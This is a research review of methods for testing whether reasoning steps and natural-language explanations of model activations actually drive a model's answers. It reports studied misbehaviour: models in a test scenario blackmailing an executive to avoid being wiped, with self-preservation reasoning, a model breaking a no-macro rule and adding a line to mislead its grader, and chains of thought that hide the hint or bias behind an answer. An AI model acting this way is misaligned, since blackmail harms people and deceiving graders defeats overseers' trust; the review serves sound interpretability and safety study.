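Researchers test the steps of a written rationale by deleting, rewriting or regenerating them and recording whether the model's answer changes. The rationale is usually a chain of thought, and each step tested is a sentence or short paragraph rather than a word. The model has both the question and the rationale when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. If the shortcut is enough to produce the answer, deleting any step leaves the answer unchanged, even if the step is correct and sensible.

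### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a TV, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what share of the population has at least four, and its chain of thought multiplies the two figures to get 7.2 percent. The tests were:

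- Cutting the reasoning short. The model has to answer after the first sentence, then after the first two, and so on.
- Inserting a mistake. Another model rewrites one sentence so that it is wrong, and the tested model continues from there. When "24 percent" became "20 percent", the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent.
- Paraphrasing. Another model, which has no access to the question, rewords the beginning, and the tested model continues.
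- Filler. Dots replace the whole chain, to check whether the model benefits just from having more text to process.

The first two tests gave very different results for different kinds of question. The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the chain or inserted a mistake:

| Questions | Cutting short | Mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
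|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Choosing the end of a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy science questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. A step can therefore be load-bearing, in that it affects the answer, without making the answer more likely to be correct.

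If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing text to reach it. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc, but add that it can still be faithful. For example, the model may have done the same multiplication silently. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model uses what is written, but it may not have relied on the original version of that step. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the chain or corrected the mistake as it continued. *LIFT* (2025) uses cutting as an independent check because an unnatural or inconsistent step can disturb everything after it.

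Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the model relying on information hidden in the exact wording. Paraphrasing cannot show whether the content matters, because a good paraphrase keeps the content. Filler did not improve accuracy, so extra processing alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning in this model. Accuracy fell slightly on two sets of questions, possibly because long rows of dots are unlike the model's training data.

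The shortcut may matter more in stronger models. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter one did.

### Cutting today's longer reasoning short

Current reasoning models write dozens or hundreds of steps, where the 2023 model wrote about four sentences. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how early four such models, including DeepSeek-R1, could stop and still answer a math problem correctly. On average, the researchers could cut the last 61 to 93 percent of the steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough at least half the time.

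Nearly all the reasoning may be padding, but Zhai and colleagues count from one step, not zero, so they can't distinguish a very informative first step from a question the model could answer with no reasoning.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning chains of gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. They left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The boundary came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the reasoning for Gemma, depending on the problem set, and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident of a different answer and later dropped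 it, so the earlier reasoning did affect the result. After the boundary, the model often wrote that it was checking or doubting its answer, but its final answer hardly changed.

As a check, Scalena and colleagues slightly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues had done:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
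|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because when the changes came after the boundary, the model still had the intact earlier text, which was enough for the answer, but when they came before it, the model had no later text to help it recover. Text that the model doesn't need can also mislead it, since the answer changed in 28 percent of runs when half the later numbers were wrong (bottom right).

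### Resampling one sentence

Forcing an early answer also underrates plans. A sentence such as "let's convert this to decimal" may determine the result, but a model that has to answer immediately afterward hasn't done the conversion yet. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. To test a sentence *S*, they do the following:

1. Keep the text before *S* and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
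2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from *S*. A separate model turns sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair.
3. Keep the text up to and including *S* and let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

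importance of *S* = *D*( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with *S* )

Suppose 80 percent of continuations with the sentence give the answer 19, compared with 30 percent of those without it, and the rest give 20. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Because the model writes all the replacement text itself, as a natural continuation of what came before, resampling avoids the gaps and MASK tokens that made word deletion hard to interpret. The model can also reach the same result another way, as it could have if it had not written the sentence.

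One of their examples is the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer misses the importance of sentence 13.

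Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied one 14-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 20 chains for ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The method needs such problems because the answers have to vary. It also takes a lot of computation, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The average chain in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a chain of that length takes about 14,400 continuations.

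*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares resampled sentences, which the model itself produces at a given point in its reasoning, with less natural insertions. In the test scenario, a model playing an office assistant learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed things such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, had little effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects differed less, with the model changing its plan after 67 percent of the resampled sentences and 62 to 65 percent of the others.

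### When the model restates the step

Removing one sentence from a rationale may not show whether the model relies on it, because the model may write the same thing two sentences later. Other steps may also already contain the information, which is why *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists interventions on single steps among its negative results.

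Macar and colleagues handle restatement by resampling repeatedly. If a sentence similar to the removed one appears later, they resample from that point. They count the rounds needed until the idea no longer reappears, and call this count resilience. They then recalculate importance using only the continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears.

In the blackmail scenario, they did this for four reasoning models, with 20 chains each. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Removing them completely had almost no effect on the outcome (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. With the original measure, all the categories had looked about equally important.

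The result for plans is less convincing than the one for self-preservation. A model that blackmails someone has usually written down a plan to do so, so selecting the continuations without a plan also selects those without blackmail, whether or not the first planning sentence caused anything. For self-preservation, even this kind of selection had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues still don't claim that self-preservation plays no part inside the model, because they tested only what it wrote.

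### What a step adds

A divergence can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. In the earlier example, a sentence that lowered the share of 19s from 70 to 20 percent would also score 0.58. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure from reinforcement learning, called the advantage:

advantage = *P*(original answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(original answer, continuing from before it)

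They estimated each probability from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8 percent of the steps by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential, and the share was even lower with its long reasoning mode on. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect. A similar remark later, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

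However, a step with a low advantage may still be necessary. For example, a model evaluating a logical expression may be certain to work out one part of it correctly. That step has zero advantage because the model would have written it anyway, but the answer might be wrong without it. Bogdan and colleagues come closer to testing necessity by requiring the replacement step to have a different meaning. Their test works badly in this case, though, because a model that is nearly certain to write a step produces almost no alternatives.

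Du and colleagues also found that with long reasoning switched on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely at every step rose from 24 to 61 percent. They conclude that the model had effectively solved those problems before it started writing. But every continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model would reliably reach the correct answer, not that it could have skipped the reasoning.

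### Which steps matter?

The answer depends partly on the test:

| Test | Task | Steps with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers, Bogdan and colleagues | Math | Calculations |
| Resampling, Bogdan and colleagues | Math | Plans, doubts and backtracking |
| Advantage, Du and colleagues, long reasoning | Math, correct answers | Calculations and doubts |
| Advantage, Du and colleagues, short reasoning | Math, correct answers | Doubts and self-checks |
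| Advantage, Du and colleagues, either mode | Math, wrong answers | Statements of the final answer |
| Repeated resampling, Macar and colleagues | Blackmail scenario | Plans |

Tests that force the model to answer early rate calculations as more important because a calculation changes what the model can answer right away. When steps are resampled, many calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan.

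Doubts appear in three of the rows, yet Scalena and colleagues found that doubts after the commitment boundary had little effect. These findings are compatible because Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences after the model had settled on an answer, and because even the most important kinds of step in Du and colleagues' data were mostly inconsequential. A "wait" can change the answer while the model is undecided, but models keep writing "wait" long after they have decided.

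A reader also cannot easily pick out the important steps. Du and colleagues asked four language models to judge importance from the text, and even the best scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. They then trained judges for this task. Of the stronger judges' top picks, 55 to 60 percent were consequential in chains that ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8 to 16 percent in chains that ended in a correct answer.

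### Removing a step from the weights

A model keeps the knowledge in a reasoning step even after the step is deleted from the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore alter the model's weights. If one step is "metal conducts heat", for example, they train the model to make that sentence less likely, then ask the question again without allowing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model was using the knowledge in that step.

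They use a loss that *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) gives as:

loss = (2/*β*) × average of log(1 + (*p*_new / *p*_original)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text to be unlearned, and *β* controls how the training updates shrink as *p*_new falls toward zero. The shrinking updates limit the damage to the model. A second term keeps the model's predictions on steps from other questions close to what they were. Tutek and colleagues unlearn each sentence separately, starting from the original model. They train only on content words such as nouns and verbs, because training on every word often left the model unable to write out any reasoning.

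They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. A chain passes if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. For comparison, they also had another model insert a mistake into the written chain. The table gives the percentage of chains for which each method changed the answer, on two of the sets:

| Model | Science: unlearning | Science: mistake | Multi-step facts: unlearning | Multi-step facts: mistake |
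|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 | 31.1 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 31.6 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 | 27.6 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points, so unlearning did not simply break them. It did change 0.5 to 5 percent of the answers to other questions from the same set. Because one changed answer is enough for a chain to pass, each extra step raises the chance that it passes by accident. With five steps and a 3 percent chance of an accidental change at each, about 14 percent of chains would pass. Most of the figures in the table are well above that, but other questions are a weak control, and unlearning an irrelevant sentence on the same topic would be a better one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes reporting the share of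 steps whose unlearning changes the answer, which would also make long and short chains easier to compare.

A chain that fails the test may still be faithful, because the training may not have removed the knowledge, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

They also use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, because they can assume that it reaches the answer by the same route only in those cases. Scalena and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping only questions where the reasoning made a large difference. The two sets of results therefore describe almost entirely different cases, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

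People's judgments of which steps matter agreed only weakly with the results of the unlearning test. Participants' ratings of how well 100 steps supported the model's answer had a correlation of 0.15 with the fall in the answer's probability after unlearning.

### Steps that change the answer but don't report its cause

A step can be load-bearing for the answer and still misreport how the model got there. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the beginning of the chain and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the chain, usually without a sudden jump at any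 one sentence. The sentences therefore affected the answer, but they left out the hint that had led the model to write them.

They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B evaluated identical resumes under different names. Differences in what the model wrote, such as whether a candidate was overqualified, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the gap in its evaluations between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning.

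Macar and colleagues regard this as real but biased reasoning, not a story made up afterward. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and applies the unlearning test to chains that had failed a hint test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which the steps must affect the answer, identify all the causally important factors, and correctly describe how those factors relate. The hinted chains fail this standard because they leave out the hint. Cutting, resampling and unlearning can show that a step has an effect, but they can't find a cause that the text omits.

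Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness, so they often plant a cause, such as a hint (*SIFT*, 2026). They then know at least one thing a complete explanation should include. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used this method on explanations that models wrote after answering, where deleting a sentence can't change the answer because the model has already given it. A line attributing a wrong option to an expert made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason.

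The models might still have used the expert's opinion while writing the explanation without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named, and altered the activations along it. In the most promising case, this clearly affected what the model was about to write. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

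## How can an explanation of an activation be divided into testable claims?

Researchers divide an activation explanation by rewriting its phrases as separate claims, so that they can change one without changing the others. This is harder than dividing a chain of thought, which is already written in sentences. An activation explanation is often written in loose phrases. One phrase may make several claims, and the same claim may appear in every paragraph. Many of these patterns come from the verbalizer's training.

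### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train to describe the activations of a third model, the target, which they leave unchanged. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, in which the rescaled activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It receives the explanation without the original text, and a final learned step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

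Plain copies don't work. The verbalizer has never received an activation where a token should be, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage, for which Claude Opus 4.5 summarized many snippets of text. The verbalizer learned to write the summary when given the activation from the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. After that, the two train together without summaries:

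1. Collect activations from the target as it processes ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations of them.
3. Have the reconstructor estimate each activation from its explanation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors, and adjust the verbalizer to make explanations that led to small errors more likely.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the verbalizer's text became garbled even though the reconstructions kept improving.

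Write *h* for the original activation, *ĥ* for the estimate and *h̄* for the average activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, and the usual measure of success compares that distance with the result of always guessing the average:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage, and those for three Claude models ended at 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld point out that this measure compares vectors rather than claims. A value of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of the claims are true, and it does not show which claims the reconstructor used.

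Other systems answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The best known are LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which learn from questions with known answers. Their answers are easier to divide into claims because the question fixes the topic, but the question also makes it easier to guess a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such systems, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an Activation Oracle and an NLA described the same activations, and the two descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. A list of claims therefore depends on the system that produced the text as well as on the activation.

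### What auditors do with the explanations

Auditors mostly use activation explanations to get ideas about why a model behaved oddly. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

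In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors of Claude Opus 4.8 also found apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

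Auditors also count how many transcripts have explanations that make a particular claim. According to Anthropic, explanations showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA explain 50 random tokens of each response, and an automated grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test, so a single phrase could decide the result. The grader had to accept "this is a safety evaluation context" but reject "Indian chemistry exam format", which describes only the kind of task. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations, which is good evidence that it classified the phrases correctly, but not that the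 phrases were true.

### Dividing the couplet explanation

The full explanation of the carrot couplet has five paragraphs, most of them built from fragments and quotations. Here are some of its phrases, rewritten as claims:

| Words in the explanation | Claim | True of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "Limerick/poem structure" | The text is a limerick | No, it is a couplet |
| | The text is a poem | Yes |
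| "The 'Foolish poetry!' header" | The text has this header | No |
| "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline" | The line ends with "rabbit" | No, it ends with "it" |
| "likely about a rabbit character who steals/eats carrots" | The verse is probably about a rabbit | The prompt doesn't settle it |
| | The rabbit steals carrots | The prompt doesn't settle it |
| | The rabbit eats carrots | The prompt doesn't settle it |

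The first phrase contains a false claim and a true one. If someone deletes the whole phrase and the reconstruction gets worse, removing either claim could be the cause.

Repetition is a bigger problem because the word "rabbit" or "rabbits" occurs 13 times, at least once in every paragraph, so deleting one mention leaves twelve. Bazzani and Mossing dealt with repetition when they had a judge infer facts about a writer, such as age or native language, from several explanations of one text. Their judge counted repetitions with the same meaning as one claim and kept claims with different meanings separate, even when they conflicted. By that rule, most mentions of rabbits in the couplet explanation merge into one claim about the coming verse. The statement that the line *ends* with "rabbit" stays separate because it is about a different part of the text.

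Quotations are awkward to divide into claims because they can assert both the prompt's exact wording and its meaning. The explanation quotes the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", which gets the wording wrong but is a nearly correct paraphrase of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Other quotations, such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit", are examples of what might come next rather than reports of the prompt.

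Accurate quotations are also a problem because they can help the reconstructor without describing anything. Bazzani and Mossing trained one NLA on activations from 12 neighboring positions, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text still reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.64. A quotation could therefore be necessary for the reconstruction because it repeats the input, even if the sentence around it describes the activation poorly.

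Hedges such as "likely" and "possibly" make claims hard to refute. Bazzani and Mossing found more hedging when they penalized false claims throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language program that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty wrote "likely university setting", which is safer but much less informative. They then applied the penalty only briefly at the end of training, which reduced false claims with little added vagueness.

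Finally, some claims make sense only together. "The rabbit steals carrots" presupposes a rabbit, so it still implies that the verse is about a rabbit even after that claim is deleted.

Much of this style comes from the supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for the four or five features most useful for predicting the next words. They invited it to hedge when the next words were uncertain, include examples from the text, and show one pattern in several forms. They also required the last feature to describe the very end of the snippet, which is presumably why the couplet explanation finishes with a paragraph about the "final token". The style persisted through later training, although nothing in the reconstruction loss requires it. A different summarizing prompt might produce explanations that are easier to divide.

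### What makes a good unit

A good unit is a single claim that makes sense by itself and can be removed without changing the others. It is reasonable to choose units by meaning rather than exact wording because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstructions.

The first two requirements are familiar from fact-checking. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, credits Min and colleagues, who developed the FActScore measure, with dividing text into facts in 2023 to evaluate its accuracy. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) requires each fact to express one event, state or relationship and to be understandable without the surrounding text, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to. Each fact must also correspond to a specific part of the original, which matters here because editing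 a claim requires knowing where it is.

The model that extracts the claims must also leave their errors uncorrected. If the extractor is given the prompt, it might change "limerick" to "poem", and the false claim would never be tested. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they are implausible or contradict each other. It also limits the extractor to ten claims per answer, which is too few for an explanation with as many claims as the one for the couplet.

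The third requirement is the hardest to meet for ablation, though fact-checkers don't need it because they never delete anything. One option is to test dependent claims as a group. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when comparing explanations with experts' reasoning. A high temperature and a fast heart rate may support a diagnosis of sepsis only in combination, so *T-FIX* scores all the claims that bear on one expert criterion together. An activation explanation has no such list of criteria, so a researcher has to find the groups in the text.

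Splitting can also lose information that no single claim contains. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, asked models whether photographs supported captions such as "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons." Judging each fact separately and combining the verdicts by rule worked worse than judging the whole caption. Presenting the facts together, as parts of one caption, worked about as well as the whole caption or slightly better. This is a good reason to test a claim's necessity by editing it inside the full explanation rather than giving the reconstructor one claim at a time. A sufficiency test has to isolate the claim, so a poor result may come from the missing context.

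The number of claims found in a text depends on the extraction method. Huang's extractor found more than one fact in 11 percent of sentences from SNLI, a collection of short statements about photographs. The extractor used by Vethiappan and colleagues did so in 36 percent, though the two sets of SNLI sentences were not identical. A statement such as "5 percent of the claims are grounded" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the extraction method, because an ungrounded phrase counts as three failures if it is split into three claims.

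### Lessons from descriptions of neurons

Descriptions of single neurons also bundle claims together. A neuron computes one number for each token, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses one model to draft descriptions from texts that strongly activate a neuron. A second model splits the drafts into conditions, each a complete sentence beginning "This neuron activates when", but may not summarize or paraphrase them. A clustering step then groups similar conditions, and a last model rewrites one condition from each group to better predict the neuron's activations on other texts.

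For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the second model split three drafts into 16 conditions, which were then grouped into six final descriptions. The first draft was entirely about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final descriptions mentions calculation. The topic apparently got lost in the grouping. One description mentions double curly brackets, which seem to be the marks that highlighted the activating tokens for the first model. That description is probably a mistake, and splitting the drafts into conditions did not remove it.

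Separate sentences can make overlapping claims. Another neuron's three final descriptions cover the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. If the last is right, the first two add little. If the neuron responds only to university towns, the first is too narrow and the last too broad. A score that rewards only correct hits would not penalize the broad description, because it covers every town that activates the neuron. Liu and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which should also fall when a description predicts activity where there is none.

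This scoring is easier than testing an NLA's claims because one can compare a condition for a neuron directly with the neuron's activity on many texts. A claim in an activation explanation is about one activation at one position, and the reconstruction test can check it only through another trained model.

### Sorting the claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sort claims about the input by how specific they are. For a text on Korean history, a theme might be that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity might be a historical figure named Jungjong, and a detail might be an alleged quotation. They found that themes were correct more often than details. In the couplet explanation, "poem" is a theme, "rabbit" is an entity, and the "Foolish poetry!" header is a detail. A single average across the three levels can mislead, since an explanation might have accurate themes and almost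 entirely invented details.

A claim's subject matters even more, because it determines what evidence could settle the claim. Take the word "rabbit":

- The input contains "rabbit". Reading the prompt shows that this is false.
- The activation represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. Testing this requires evidence about what information the activation holds.
- The activation causes the model to write "rabbit". Testing this requires changing the activation, as in the experiment that turned "rabbit" into "mouse".

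The second claim can be true even when the third is false. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and found 15 internal features that each responded strongly to a particular name. With all 15 removed, the model still preferred the right name in 98 percent of the prompts. The activations represented the names in those features, but the model's answer hardly depended on them.

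Bazzani and Mossing sort claims slightly differently, into claims about the text, claims about how it will continue, and claims that nobody can check. They grade the first kind against the text. During the brief factuality training, the judge also compared claims about the continuation with four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each. A claim such as "the next line will mention a rabbit" can therefore be tested separately, without access to the activation. Claims about the model's inner state received neither reward nor penalty, though these are often the ones auditors care about most, such as the claim that "No_macro_used=True" was a trick. An NLA can thus become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model.

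### Four ways to edit a claim

Once a claim has clear boundaries, a researcher can delete it, mask it, flip it to a false alternative or make it more general. Applied to the phrase "rhyme about a rabbit", the four edits make different comparisons:

| Edit | Edited phrase | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "rhyme" | Does mentioning a rabbit help at all? |
| Mask | "rhyme about a ___" | Does the word help if the phrase keeps its shape? |
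| Flip | "rhyme about a mouse" | Does it matter that the animal is a rabbit and not a mouse? |
| Generalize | "rhyme about an animal" | Does "rabbit" help more than "animal"? |

Suppose deleting the rabbit lowers the reconstruction score by 0.02, changing it to a mouse lowers it by 0.10, and changing it to an animal lowers it by 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the claim is grounded under the flip test, but deletion suggests it hardly matters. Both results are correct, because the reconstructor can estimate the activation almost as well without the rabbit, while "mouse" moves its estimate in the wrong direction.

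Deletion and masking bring back the out-of-distribution problem, because the reconstructor learned from complete explanations. Dingeto measured this indirectly on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Masking only function words, such as "the" and "of", lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.72, although these words carry little content. Paraphrasing the whole explanation lowered it slightly less, to 0.75. Even so, masking single claims gave nearly the same results as flipping them, and it separated grounded from ungrounded claims with an accuracy measure of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For that NLA, masking can therefore substitute for flipping, and it doesn't need a model to write a false alternative.

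Flipping a claim keeps the text looking normal, but there are many ways to make a claim false. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19, including a wrong number, a wrong entity, negation, and swapping cause and effect. A wrong entity works well for the couplet. Negation is riskier, because "not about a rabbit" still contains the word "rabbit", and the reconstructor may respond to that word more than to the "not". The edit should also keep any hedge, because changing "likely about a rabbit" to "about a mouse" changes both the animal and the degree of certainty.

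Generalizing is the only one of the four edits that leaves a true claim true, so it is the most direct way to test whether a detail contributes anything beyond its theme. It can also make a false claim true, as when "Loyola Chicago" becomes "a university" in the explanation of the Korean program. Dingeto's audit did not include generalizing, but it should be used more, because explanations often get the theme right and the detail wrong.

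### Checking the edits

Dingeto calls an edit valid if it flips one claim and changes nothing else. In the audit, 68.4 percent of a proprietary model's edits were valid, compared with 99.3 percent for Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small open model. Most of the invalid edits rewrote nearby material along with the target claim. These extra changes inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold, so a true rate of 2 percent would have looked like 14 percent. Dingeto therefore used Gemma's edits and checked each one for validity.

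Work on other kinds of text offers some practical checks on edits. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) accepts an edit only if it replaces one value and leaves the surrounding wording intact. It rejects replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends", for example, because that adds information, and it limits how much longer or shorter the new value may be. Huang had a model write minimally altered contradictions and required several other models to classify each one as a contradiction. For activation explanations, one could also extract the claims again after an edit and confirm that only one changed.

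Repeated claims make these checks harder to apply. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical case records, allows several changes at once if a fact appears more than once, since the record would otherwise contradict itself. For the couplet, changing the claim about the rabbit consistently means changing 13 words. The quoted line "For that is the habit of a rabbit" then loses its rhyme, so "habit" has to change as well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation to change the model's rhyme, they made 22 replacements, which would be far too many for a test of one claim. Even 13 changes may disturb the reconstruction just because there are so many. A fair control would change 13 words elsewhere in the explanation and compare how much the reconstruction score falls in each case.

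## Which claims does the reconstruction of an activation depend on?

The reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the text's topic and how it ends. Changing one specific claim in an explanation usually makes almost no difference to it, and many of these claims are false.

### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that the text could confirm or refute and judged whether each was true and how specific it was. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

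On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. For instance, one explanation said that the Korean passage refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The passage doesn't name that source, but the claim still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which the reconstructor can use.

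These trends hold only on average. The results for single claims were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor a weak check on any one of them. Reconstructions also got substantially worse when a model rewrote the explanations to remove contradictions. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the text that helped the reconstructor was probably false, although the rewriting may have removed other information too.

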